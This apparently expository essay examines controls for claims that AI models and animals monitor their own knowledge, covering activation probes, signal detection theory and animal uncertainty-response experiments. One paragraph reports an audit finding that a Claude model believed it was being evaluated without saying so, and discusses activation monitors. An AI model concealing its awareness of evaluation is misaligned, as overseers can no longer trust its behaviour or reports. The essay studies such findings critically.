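# Experimental controls for attributing knowledge and uncertainty to AI systems

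## What it takes to say that a system knows, or knows that it does not know

Metacognition means judging, or acting on, the state of one's own knowledge or decisions. Psychologists usually study it in people by asking how confident they are. Animals cannot answer that question, so comparative psychologists gave monkeys, rats and dolphins an uncertainty response, a way to decline a hard trial. They then argued for years about what the animals' choices meant. A similar argument has begun over large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some researchers report that these models represent what they know and when they are unsure. Whether such a report holds up depends mostly on experimental controls, which are extra comparisons that would expose a simpler explanation of the same result.

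*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) put tens of thousands of trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a freely available model from Meta, and marked each answer right or wrong. A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers saved the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had produced any of its answer, and tried to predict from those numbers alone whether the answer would be right.

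Their instrument was a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal activations. This one was about as simple as probes get. They averaged the activations over the questions that Llama went on to answer correctly, averaged again over the questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages, *w*, as a direction in the space of activations. For a new question with activations *h*, they computed

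score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖,

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the activations lie towards the "correct" side.

The researchers graded the scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly scores higher than a randomly chosen one it does not answer correctly. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions held out of training, the probe reached 0.804.

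Before Llama answers, something inside it separates many of the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. The model may be representing whether it has the fact, but the probe may instead have detected that the question looks easy. When the same team tried the method on another model, Mistral 7B, with questions about the birth years of notable people, the correct answers with the highest scores included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A probe that had learned only to detect fame would also have put them near the top.

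The team's own baseline leaves the less interesting explanation open. They trained a second predictor on Llama's record of right and wrong answers and the text of the questions, which a separate OpenAI model had converted into numbers. Without access to Llama's activations, this predictor scored 0.852, better than the probe. But when both predictors were trained only on trivia and tested on questions about which country a city is in, the probe scored 0.732 and the text predictor 0.663. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a signal that the wording of the question lacks. The result is fair evidence that this text predictor misses such a signal, but weaker evidence that every text predictor would, since one that better recognized obscure cities might close the gap.

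*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) puts both readings into one formula, treating the activations for a question as a combination of two parts, *h* ≈ *z*<sub>public</sub> ⊕ *z*<sub>private</sub>. The public part holds question-side information, which is any feature of the question that any model could extract, such as its subject area. The private part holds model-side information, which is any state specific to the model under study, such as whether it has retrieved the fact. Almost any mixture of the two can produce a high AUROC.

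The same difficulty arises outside trivia. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) probed a small Qwen-family model on 444 programming tasks to predict, before it wrote any code, whether its first attempt would pass the tests. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. After he removed the linear effect of prompt length from every activation, the probe still reached 0.842. The linear effect of length therefore doesn't explain the result, but the probe could be using other signs that a problem is hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) supports this concern. It reports linear probes that predict how difficult humans find a question, and others that predict the model's own success, from the same kind of pre-answer activations.

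### Possession, information and use

Discussions of such results often run together three claims, which need separate evidence.

Possession is the claim that the system has the knowledge. Llama possesses the fact that Hungerford is in the United Kingdom if it has stored that fact in a form that lets it answer questions about it. The evidence comes from performance on the first-order task, which here is answering questions about cities. A good score on that task does not show whether the system monitors its own knowledge.

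The information claim is that some internal state varies with whether the system has the knowledge, so an observer could predict one from the other. A successful probe alone supports only this claim. The information may also be public, in which case the state tracks the question's difficulty, and tracks the model's success only through that difficulty.

To say that a system uses a state is to claim that the system itself acts on it, for instance by declining, hedging or looking something up. A system can carry information without using it. The oil temperature in an engine carries information about a coming breakdown, and a mechanic can read it off a gauge, but the engine does nothing with it unless someone has fitted a cut-out switch. Similarly, a probe lets a researcher read information in a system but doesn't show that the system uses it.

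In two Llama models, stated confidence reflected little of the information that a probe found in the activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100%. On the trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.502, no better than chance, while the probe on the same model had 0.804. The gap is probably not due only to the small model's trouble with following instructions, because Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model tuned to follow them, had only 0.580 against the probe's 0.826.

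The same experiments offer weak evidence that models use this internal state when answering. Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed for an answer, and those questions scored at the low extreme of the probe's direction, below questions the models answered incorrectly. The researchers infer that the direction also captures confidence. They may be right, but an obscure name in the question could lower the score and separately trigger the "I don't know". Settling this would require changing the internal state and checking whether the answer changes.

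### Privileged access and states about states

A system that uses an internal state may still not be monitoring itself. Philosophers have long tied self-knowledge to privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger. A person knows that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, whereas anyone else would have to watch it. An AI system has privileged access when it uses information about its internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone.

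This definition suggests a test. A model with privileged access to some fact about itself should judge that fact more accurately than an outsider with the same external evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the test to temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. A model wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judged which had been used. Other models made the same judgement from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the other models could also infer the temperature, and self-reflection brought no gain in accuracy. Without this comparison, a model's correct report that its temperature was high would have looked like introspection, but the comparison suggests that the model inferred the temperature from clues in the sentence that were available to any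 reader.

On a stricter view, passing this test would not be enough for metacognition. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also require a second-order state, which represents something about the first-order states used to perform the task. For example, "Hungerford is in the United Kingdom" is first-order content, while "my answer about Hungerford was a guess" is second-order. They argue that everything a language model does depends on its internal states, so such dependence is not enough to show metacognition. A model that labels a film review as positive derives the label from its activations, but nobody calls that introspection. One state can also vary with another without representing it, just as a barometer needle and a storm both vary with air pressure but neither represents the other.

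A system could follow a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably and report it in the first person, yet the system would not be monitoring its own states. Accuracy alone therefore cannot establish a second-order state, meaning a state about the system's own states. Establishing one requires an experiment in which self-monitoring and a simple threshold rule predict different results, and ultimately evidence about how the system is organised internally.

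Work by Felix Binder and colleagues shows how a system could meet one of the two requirements without the other. They trained models to predict their own behaviour, and a model predicted itself better than an outside model with equally good information could. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but point out that the model may just be running its ordinary computation on the imagined case and reporting the result. People do something similar when they work out whether they would laugh at a joke by telling it to themselves. Steyvers and Peters (2025) write in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that human confidence is thought to rest on a separate evaluation of the representations behind a decision. They suggest that language models may not make such an evaluation unless their architecture includes one or a prompt calls for it.

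How much this matters depends on the purpose. Some philosophers hold that people, too, know their own minds by inference, using the same methods they apply to others, and Singh and colleagues grant that this kind of introspection is an easier standard to meet. An engineer who wants a model to decline the right questions doesn't need it to have second-order states, only a signal that reliably identifies those questions. Claiming that a model "knows that it does not know" requires stronger evidence.

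### Sensitivity and criterion

Even a count of declined questions needs careful interpretation, because it depends on both sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a signal separates two classes, such as questions a system can answer and questions it cannot. The criterion is the cut-off at which the system switches from answering to declining.

Take two systems, each facing 100 questions whose answers it does not know and 100 whose answers it does. System A declines 60 of the unknown questions and 20 of the known ones. System B declines 80 and 40. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such cases, assumes that every question produces some amount of doubt, and that the amounts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for known questions and one, further up the scale, for unknown questions. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity,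 *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of unknown questions declined) − *z*(share of known questions declined),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For A this is *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. For B it is *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25, again about 1.1. The systems tell known from unknown equally well. They differ only in criterion: A declines once doubt exceeds the average for known questions by 0.84 standard deviations, and B already declines at 0.25.

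If each system gets exactly the known questions right, A answers 120 questions and gets 80 right (67%), while B answers 80 and gets 60 right (75%). An observer who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that B knows itself better, when it is only more cautious. A heavier penalty for wrong answers could make A behave like B without giving it any new information about itself.

The AUROC covers every possible cut-off, so it does not depend on the criterion. Under the bell-curve assumption, both systems have an AUROC of about 0.78, close to the 0.778 that Steyvers and Peters report for the confidence of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. They also distinguish sensitivity from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated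 but has no sensitivity.

Skill at the task can also distort the results. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes measures that separate "type 1" sensitivity (performance on the task) from "type 2" sensitivity (how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones). But none of these measures shows where the signal comes from. A *d′* of 1.1 could come from self-monitoring or from skill at recognizing hard questions.

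### Clever Hans, Morgan's canon and the opposite mistake

The best-known warning that correct answers can come from something other than the skill being tested is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recounts that his owner was unconsciously giving him subtle cues, so Hans's real skill was in reading people. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed the cues with simple controls, which showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see him.

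Morgan's canon, a rule from comparative psychology, applies to such cases. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would account for it. For the Llama probe, the canon favours the explanation "the question looks easy" until a control rules that out. It requires evidence for the higher explanation, but it doesn't show that the simpler one is true. Morgan himself allowed the higher explanation where independent grounds supported it.

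A badly built test can also hide an ability. Voudouris and colleagues describe early studies that concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. The dogs did poorly when an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved it behind a screen, left the reward there and showed them the empty container. Later work found that the container itself was distracting the dogs, and other measures suggest that they do track hidden objects. Language models have had similar trouble with sums such as 100100100 + 999999, often because of the way their software splits long numbers into tokens. They did far better once researchers reduced that problem. Testing only the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B could lead to the same mistake. From its score of 0.502, a tester could have concluded that nothing in the model predicts its success, but the probe's results show that this conclusion would have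 been wrong.

Both mistakes matter in practice. Liu and colleagues give the example of a medical system that should say "I don't know" when key information about a patient is missing, so that a clinician takes over. If the system's apparent caution depends only on how unusual a question sounds, it may answer confidently when a case sounds routine but the decisive fact is missing. Conversely, a developer who wrongly concludes that the model has no usable signal of its own ignorance discards a safeguard.

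Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team worries that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as more of its thinking goes unspoken, which makes monitors that inspect activations more urgent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present an Anthropic tool that trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward a faithful description, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they report cases in which the model believed that it was being evaluated but did not say so. This is a claim about what a system knows,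 so it needs the same check as the Llama probe, which is to find out how much of it an outsider could have inferred from the prompt.

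## Animals that can decline a test

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could read a signal in Llama's activations but had little evidence that the model used it. In animal experiments, by contrast, the animal decides whether to take a test, so some signal clearly governs its behaviour, but researchers dispute what that signal is. It could be the state of the animal's own memory or perception, or a feature of the tone, picture or waiting time that any onlooker could have used.

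### A paddle for hard tones

In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues published the first study of this kind, on a single bottlenose dolphin. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes the procedure. The dolphin heard a tone and had to press the left paddle if it was 2,100 Hz and the right paddle if it was anything lower, down to 1,200 Hz. Once the dolphin had learned this first-order task, the researchers added a third paddle that let it decline a trial. Pressing this paddle replaced the trial with a 1,200 Hz tone, which the dolphin always classified correctly, according to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020).

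The dolphin seldom used the third paddle for low tones and used it more and more as the pitch approached 2,100 Hz. Those were also the tones it got wrong, because it tended to mistake a tone just under 2,100 Hz for the 2,100 Hz tone. For tones near that boundary, it slowed down on its way to the paddles, wavered between them and swept its head from side to side with its mouth open. Hampton advises against interpreting this behavior as doubt, arguing that an animal with no clear response to make will hesitate whether or not it knows that it doesn't know the answer.

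Smith's group had macaques judge the density of dots on a screen, and Michael Beran and colleagues later had monkeys of the same kind judge whether a display held more or fewer dots than a central value. The monkeys again declined most often close to the boundary.

In all these tasks, difficulty varies with something the animal can see or hear. The dolphin had earned less food after tones near 2,100 Hz, so it could have learned to press the third paddle for that band of pitches, much as it had learned to press the left paddle for 2,100 Hz. As a check, Hampton suggests moving the whole task to a new range, such as 3,100 Hz against anything from 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. A dolphin that had learned which pitches to avoid would then have to learn new ones.

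In 1998 Smith and colleagues gave two macaques a memory test whose difficulty did not depend on how it looked. The monkeys saw four random shapes in a row, then a single shape, and could either indicate whether it had been on the list or decline the test. Like people, they remembered the first and last shapes best, and they declined more often when the shape came from the middle of the list. The researchers drew the shapes at random from a set of 101, and nothing on the screen showed a shape's position in the list, so the monkeys could not have identified the hard tests by sight.

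One result from the same experiment fits less well. Both monkeys declined most often when the shape had not been on the list. This made sense for Abel, who did poorly on those tests, but the other monkey, Baker, did well on them. Hampton suspects that Baker was merely slow on these tests and had learned to decline whenever a decision took a long time. An analysis of his response times could test this.

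### Two signatures

One of the two signatures the field came to rely on is that animals decline hard tests more often than easy ones. This pattern alone does not show that an animal has a sense of doubt, because a learned habit of avoiding tones above 2,000 Hz would also produce it.

The other signature requires trials on which the animal has no way out. Researchers withhold the uncertainty response on a share of the trials and compare accuracy on these forced tests with accuracy on the tests that the animal chose to take. The difference is the chosen-forced advantage:

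chosen-forced advantage = accuracy on chosen tests − accuracy on forced tests.

*Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) traces both measures to a 1989 undergraduate thesis on pigeons and a 1999 pigeon study by Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth.

Suppose a monkey has to pick out a remembered picture from four. In 100 tests, it remembers the picture 60 times and is always right, and it guesses the other 40 times and is right 10 times. If it has to take every test, it scores 70%. If it can decline tests, and declines 20 of those it has forgotten and 6 of those it remembers, it takes 74 tests and gets 59 right, or 80%, an advantage of 10 points. If it declines 26 tests at random, it still scores about 70% on the rest and has no advantage. A positive advantage means that the animal disproportionately declined tests it would have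 failed.

Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced tests is more informative than counting declined tests, but only if the tests are otherwise comparable. Suppose an animal is 90% accurate after a short delay and 60% accurate after a long one, and half the tests follow each delay. If it declines every test after a long delay, it will score 90% on the tests it takes and 75% on forced tests, even if it never consults its memory when deciding whether to decline. Comparing chosen and forced tests at the same delay removes this artefact. Even then, higher accuracy on chosen tests doesn't identify the signal the animal uses to decide. It might decline because its memory is weak, or because it is fidgeting after a lapse of attention that also impaired its memory.

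The size of the accuracy advantage on accepted tests depends on how readily the animal declines (its criterion) as well as on how well it monitors itself (its sensitivity). An animal that declines only two tests in a hundred can hardly raise its accuracy on the rest, even if it monitors itself well. A small advantage is therefore weak evidence of poor self-monitoring.

### Hampton's monkeys

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment combined both signatures with a memory task, and had two rhesus monkeys choose whether to take the test before it appeared. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, writes that the experiment came to be considered the gold standard for work with animals.

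The task was delayed matching to sample. A monkey studied a clip-art picture on a touchscreen, the screen went blank for a delay, and the monkey then had to find the same picture among distractors. Hampton lengthened the delay until each monkey scored between chance and perfect, so that it would remember on some trials and forget on others. He introduced the choice to decline the test only after this adjustment.

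At the end of the delay, before any test pictures appeared, the monkey usually saw two options. It could touch one to accept the test, and would then get a favourite food for a correct answer and nothing for an error. It could touch the other to decline the test and get a less attractive food for certain. On the remaining trials, only the option to take the test appeared. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take.

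Hampton then manipulated memory directly. On some trials he left out the picture to be studied but ran the rest of the trial as usual, so the monkey reached the choice with nothing to remember. The monkeys declined the great majority of these tests. He also varied the delay, and they declined more often after long delays than after short ones. Crystal reproduces data from one monkey that show it declining more often as the delay grew, while its accuracy fell much less on chosen tests than on forced tests.

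The trials without a sample matter because Hampton could be certain that the monkey had no memory of a sample from that trial. With a faint tone or a long delay, an experimenter can only estimate how likely the animal is to fail. However, the experiment tested very few monkeys. Shea and Heyes, in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, cite it as evidence about "at least one rhesus macaque", and it doesn't support a much broader claim.

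### What an early choice removes

Asking an animal to accept or decline a test before it begins removes any cue that only the test can produce. Monkeys that do not know which picture to touch often look back and forth between them, and animals generally respond more slowly when they are about to make an error. If the uncertainty response is on the screen alongside the pictures, a monkey can learn to use it after wavering or pausing for a long time. It can then choose quite well which tests to decline by attending to its own behaviour, which an observer could also see.

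A simultaneous choice has another weakness, which Hampton calls response competition. An animal that knows the answer is strongly drawn to it and acts at once, while one that doesn't know is more likely to end up declining because no answer draws it strongly. This requires neither self-monitoring nor learning about hesitation. Response competition could explain the choices of the dolphin and of the macaques that memorized lists, but not those of Hampton's monkeys, who had no answer to touch when they chose.

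The monkeys might still have relied on cues already available at the end of the delay. Eaton and colleagues suggest that the delay itself could be one, since the monkeys could have learned that they do badly after long waits. That would explain why they declined more often after long delays, but not the advantage that Hampton found before he began to vary the delay. Noises, itches and bouts of grooming during the study phase are harder to rule out, because each could both spoil a memory and serve as a cue that the test will go badly. Hampton also considers a more general state of inattention, which a monkey might recognize from its own posture or arousal. He replies that this could explain the trials without a sample only if the appearance of a picture triggered the attentive state. A picture appearing on a screen may well rouse a monkey in this way. Hampton considers self-monitoring the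 most likely explanation of his results but calls this conclusion tentative.

### Rats and pigeons

In 2007, Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted Hampton's design for three rats. A rat heard a burst of noise and had to classify it as short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds). Noises of 3.62 and 4.42 seconds were the hardest to classify. After the noise, two openings lit up. If the rat put its nose into one, two levers slid out, one for "short" and one for "long". A correct press earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. If the rat chose the other opening, it got three pellets and no test. On forced trials, only the opening that led to the test lit up.

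The rats showed both signatures. They declined more often as the noises became harder to classify, and their accuracy fell more steeply with difficulty on tests they were forced to take than on tests they chose to take.

Choosing early rules out fewer alternative explanations here than it did with Hampton's monkeys. The rats chose before any lever was available, so neither hesitation between levers nor response competition can explain the result. But they had already heard the noise, and its length determined how hard the test was. A rat could have learned to decline after noises of about four seconds. Foote and Crystal did not test new durations, so Hampton leaves this simpler explanation open.

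A rat that guessed between two levers would be right half the time and earn three pellets on average, the same as for declining. Even on the hardest noises, then, the rats could expect little extra food from declining, and how often they declined probably reflected a preference for a certain reward as much as their uncertainty. The comparison between chosen and forced tests is therefore better evidence of uncertainty than the overall rate of declining.

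Pigeons did worse. Inman and Shettleworth (1999) gave four pigeons a delayed matching task with an option to escape the test. In their first experiment, the escape option appeared with the test. They also tried a stricter arrangement in which the birds chose before the test. Hampton reports that neither this study nor a later one by Sutton and Shettleworth, with seven pigeons, found metacognitive performance when the birds had to choose first. Crystal describes the 1999 results as possible signs of metacognition that the later study put in doubt.

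The pigeons may have failed mainly because the task was hard. Iwasaki and colleagues (2019) argue that delayed matching places heavy demands on a pigeon's working memory, because the sample changes on every trial. They note that pigeons did seem to monitor their perception in other experiments, and think it may be too early to conclude that pigeons cannot monitor their memory.

### Betting after the answer

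In a 2007 study, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had macaques make the judgement after the test instead of before it. Each monkey saw six pictures one after another and then nine at once, only one of which had been among the six. It touched the picture it took to be the familiar one and, before learning whether it was right, chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon gave a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error. The low-confidence icon gave a small reward either way, a single token in the version that Ferrigno and colleagues (2019) describe. The tokens accumulated on the screen, and the monkey received food when it had enough of them.

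A monkey that guessed among the nine pictures would be right about one time in nine, so the sensible choice after a guess was the low-confidence icon. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors. This tendency also carried over from perceptual tests to this memory test, which is evidence against its being a habit tied to particular stimuli.

Because the monkeys had already answered, answering could not compete with wagering. But they could now base the wager on anything that had happened during the test, including their own hesitation. Kornell and colleagues reported that slow responses went with errors and with low wagers. A monkey that bet low after every slow answer would do just as well in the memory task as in the perceptual task, so transfer between the tasks doesn't rule out hesitation as the explanation. Hampton had largely ruled it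 out by having monkeys choose before the test.

### Looking before choosing

In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter tested chimpanzees, orangutans and human children. The experimenter put food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The subject could pick only one tube, but could first bend down and look through them. The apes and children generally chose at once if they had watched the food go in, and tended to look first if they had not.

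The design needs little training, and the experimenter controls what the animal has seen. Each tube is equally likely to hold the food, so the animal can't tell from the tubes' appearance where the food is. Response competition remains a problem, because an animal that knows where the food is may reach for it before it can do anything else. An animal might also just search until it sees food and then take it.

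Later results make simple searching an unlikely explanation for apes. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that when looking took more effort, apes cut back on it mainly when they already knew where the food was. They also looked less when an experimenter shook the right tube and the food rattled. The critical test of response competition uses better food, which under that explanation should make an informed ape reach for the tube even faster. In the one published test with apes, better food led them to check more, even when they didn't need to. Subias and colleagues are still cautious because apes may simply enjoy looking at good food.

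Results for other species were mixed. Rhesus monkeys behaved like the apes, but only some capuchin monkeys did, and only under some conditions. Western scrub jays, which store food, looked into the tubes more often when they had not seen the food hidden, when time had passed or when someone had moved it. In a study by Juliane Bräuer and colleagues, ten dogs hardly ever looked through a window to check two boxes before choosing, even though they chose at chance when they had not seen the food go in. In a later study, dogs needed only to look through a gap in a fence, and they did so more often when they had not seen the food hidden. The dogs in the earlier study may therefore have failed to check because the apparatus was awkward.

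Eaton and colleagues tested one arctic fox, a 13-year-old called Burton, and found no difference in looking between trials on which he had seen the food hidden and trials on which he had not. In their first experiment, he was also no more accurate after watching. If watching did not leave him better informed, his knowledge did not differ between the two kinds of trial, and the null result for looking provides little evidence about whether foxes can monitor what they know.

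### Which species pass

*Metacognition in animals* (2009) reports that researchers applying the two signatures had concluded that rhesus monkeys, dolphins and rats have metacognition and that pigeons apparently do not. The paper then questions whether the signatures are enough to establish metacognition.

Qu and colleagues pooled 11 studies of animals other than primates, covering rats, pigeons, crows and honeybees. Each study tested between two and ten animals, for a total of 55. They left out the dolphin because they could not average results from a single subject. Across the studies, accuracy was 6 percentage points higher on tests the animals chose to take than on tests they were forced to take (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.2). The animals declined the hardest tests about 30 percentage points more often than the easiest. Qu and colleagues conclude that the four species can monitor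 uncertainty.

Their own breakdown by species supports a narrower conclusion. The figures below are differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Species | Studies | Chosen-forced advantage | Extra declining on the hardest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 5 | 10.4 (5.2 to 15.5) | 29.0 (6.9 to 51.2), from 4 studies |
| Pigeon | 4 | 2.5 (−2.8 to 7.8) | 29.5 (6.7 to 52.3) |
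| Large-billed crow | 1 | 1.0 (−9.2 to 11.2) | 38.0 (−17.2 to 93.2) |
| Honeybee | 1 | 8.1 (−3.2 to 19.4) | 13.1 (−114.8 to 141.0) |

Only rats show a clear chosen-forced advantage, meaning that they are more accurate on tests they choose to take than on tests they are forced to take. Pigeons declined hard tests about as readily as rats did but were hardly more accurate on the tests they chose, as one would expect if they had learned which tests look hard. Pigeons still do well on Qu and colleagues' composite score because it averages the two measures, so declining hard tests much more often than easy ones can make up for a negligible advantage in accuracy.

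The timing of the choice may also matter. The advantage was 8 points in the designs that Qu and colleagues class as retrospective, and 2.5 points, not reliably different from zero, in the four designs where the choice came before the test. We would expect a gap in this direction if hesitation and response competition produced part of the effect in the retrospective designs. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), and results varied so much across studies that the averages are uncertain. Qu and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out associative learning. Crystal also came to take that objection seriously after models without self-monitoring reproduced both signatures.

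Their tally of information-seeking studies is less demanding. An animal had to succeed only once to pass, and the statistical test compared pass rates with an expected rate of zero, which almost any success would exceed. Pass rates ranged from zero for the horses and the one fox to 82% for rats, 85% for scrub jays and 100% for the five ravens.

The evidence is firmer for primates. According to Subias and colleagues, researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques keep track of at least part of their own thinking and act on it. Hampton (2019) holds that some of this behaviour appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. The evidence comes from several designs with different weaknesses, so a sceptic needs more than one alternative explanation. For example, hesitation could explain the wagers, but not the choices that Hampton's monkeys made before their test appeared.

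Capuchins remain the unsettled case. They have often failed to look for missing information, but Subias and colleagues cite work in which they expressed confidence accurately when judging confidence did not compete with answering. Eaton and colleagues note that capuchins in one perceptual discrimination study rarely or never used the uncertainty response. With so few declined trials, researchers cannot tell whether the monkeys failed to notice which tests were hard or noticed and preferred to gamble.

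## Models that explain declining without self-monitoring

For years, the chosen-forced advantage, meaning higher accuracy on tests an animal chooses than on tests it has to take, seemed to require self-monitoring. Inman and Shettleworth had argued in 1999 that an animal without metacognition would be equally accurate on both. In 2008, J. David Smith, Michael Beran and colleagues used a simulation to show that this argument was wrong. Their simulated animals could not monitor themselves, yet they declined hard tests more often than easy ones and were more accurate on the tests they chose. The result also cast doubt on the group's own work, which had begun with a dolphin study.

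### The strongest response wins

Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote explain the simulation in *Metacognition in animals*, one of two 2009 papers with that title. It assumes that an animal responds most strongly at the trained extremes of a scale, and that the response weakens exponentially towards the middle. Declining always brings the same reward, so it is equally attractive whatever the stimulus. On every trial, the simulated animal makes whichever response is strongest.

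Take a scale from −5 to 5, on which the correct response is "low" for anything below 0 and "high" for anything above it. Each classifying response has a strength of

strength = exp(−0.5*d*),

where *d* is the distance from that response's own end of the scale. Declining has a fixed strength of 0.2. At 4, the strength of "high" is 0.61, so the animal responds "high". At 2 it is 0.22, which is just enough. At 1 it is 0.14, and the animal declines. The changeover comes where exp(−0.5*d*) = 0.2, which gives *d* = 2 ln 5, or about 3.2. Declining therefore wins within 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 steps of the boundary on either side.

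The animal declines only the stimuli that are hardest to classify, but it never estimates its chance of being right. It has not even learned to avoid the middle of the scale. Declining is no more attractive at 0 than at 5, and the animal declines at 0 only because the other responses are weak there.

### Why noise makes chosen trials more accurate

So far this animal perceives every stimulus exactly, so it makes no errors on forced trials and has no chosen-forced advantage. Because real perception is noisy, suppose instead that the animal can respond only to its impression of a stimulus. Its impressions follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 2 steps, and any impression beyond an end of the scale counts as that end.

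When the stimulus is 1, the correct response is "high". On a forced trial the animal answers wrongly whenever its impression falls below 0, which happens 31% of the time. If it can decline, it makes an error only when its impression falls below −1.8, which happens 8% of the time. It also declines some trials that it would have got right, those with impressions between 0 and 1.8. Its accuracy still rises, because it would have been right on only 60% of the trials it declines, compared with 81% of those it takes.

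The same calculation for four stimuli gives these results:

| Steps from the boundary | Declined | Correct when forced | Correct when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| 2 | 43% | 84% | 95% |
| 3 | 26% | 93% | 99% |
| 4 | 13% | 98% | over 99% |

Both signatures appear, and the advantage in accuracy grows as the task gets harder. The advantage remains when chosen and forced trials are compared at the same difficulty, as they are in each row of the table.

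A chosen-forced advantage at a single stimulus value rules out the explanation that the animal merely looks up how risky each stimulus is. The simulated animal uses its impression on that trial, which is privileged access in a minimal sense because an onlooker who knew only the stimulus could not recover that impression. But the impression is about the stimulus, and nothing in the model represents the impression itself. The advantage can therefore be evidence that an animal uses private information without being evidence that it has second-order states.

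### Fading memories and unrewarded declining

Crystal and Foote accepted that the model explained the results from their own rats and applied it to Hampton's monkeys. They replaced the position on a scale with the strength of a memory trace, which fades during the delay. The monkey responds from memory when the trace is strong and declines when the trace has faded below the fixed strength of the decline response. They call the trace a primary representation and argue that metacognition would need a secondary, or second-order, representation.

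Crystal and Foote argue that a fading trace can also explain declining on the trials where Hampton omitted the picture. Those trials create no new trace, but the monkey still has one from the previous trial. That trace would be very weak by then, so the monkey would decline.

This works, but it needs an assumption that the rat model did not need in the same form. Hampton's monkeys had no picture to touch when they chose, so the model must assume that the memory itself made them more likely to choose the test. A monkey could learn this, because taking the test when its memory trace is strong usually brings food. But it would then have learned to act on the strength of its own memory, which some researchers would call self-monitoring. Crystal and Foote would not, on the grounds that every representation is internal and a monkey also uses its memory trace when it simply picks the matching picture.

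Smith's group responded to its own criticism by removing the reward for declining. Crystal and Foote looked for rewards that remained. In one such experiment, a wrong answer brought a 20-second time-out, while declining brought the next trial at once. Crystal and Foote simulated this schedule with declining at many fixed strengths and found that the food earned per minute was highest at an intermediate strength. On average, a guess between two answers earns half a pellet and adds 10 seconds of time-out, so an animal that earns more than three pellets a minute overall gets more food by declining than by guessing. The monkeys had also earned food in earlier experiments for the joystick movement they now used to decline.

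*Reinforcement and Metacognition* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009) describes a hypothetical quiz show that pays $1,000 for naming the right one of two football teams and takes nothing away for a wrong answer. A contestant who knows nothing about football, and knows it, should still guess. Even a self-monitoring animal therefore needs a reason to decline, so the existence of a reward does not settle whether the animal has metacognition. That depends on what information the animal uses when it decides. The two sceptics who wrote the rat study and their critics could agree on this point.

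Crystal and Foote also argue that a transfer test, which uses new stimuli or tasks, is weaker than it looks. It gives good evidence against the idea that an animal has only learned to decline particular stimuli, because the test doesn't use those stimuli. But a general readiness to decline carries over to any new stimuli or task. Suppose a monkey has learned to classify by density and by size, but could previously decline only in the density task. When it can first decline in the size task, it will show the familiar pattern of declining most often on middling sizes, because its responses to those sizes are already weak.

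Their argument is less convincing for a task the animal has never been trained on. They assume that all the new responses would be weak, usually weaker than the readiness to decline, which predicts that the animal will decline nearly every trial. If it instead declined mainly the hard trials from the start, a fixed readiness to decline could not explain the difference between hard and easy trials.

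### Payoffs instead of response strengths

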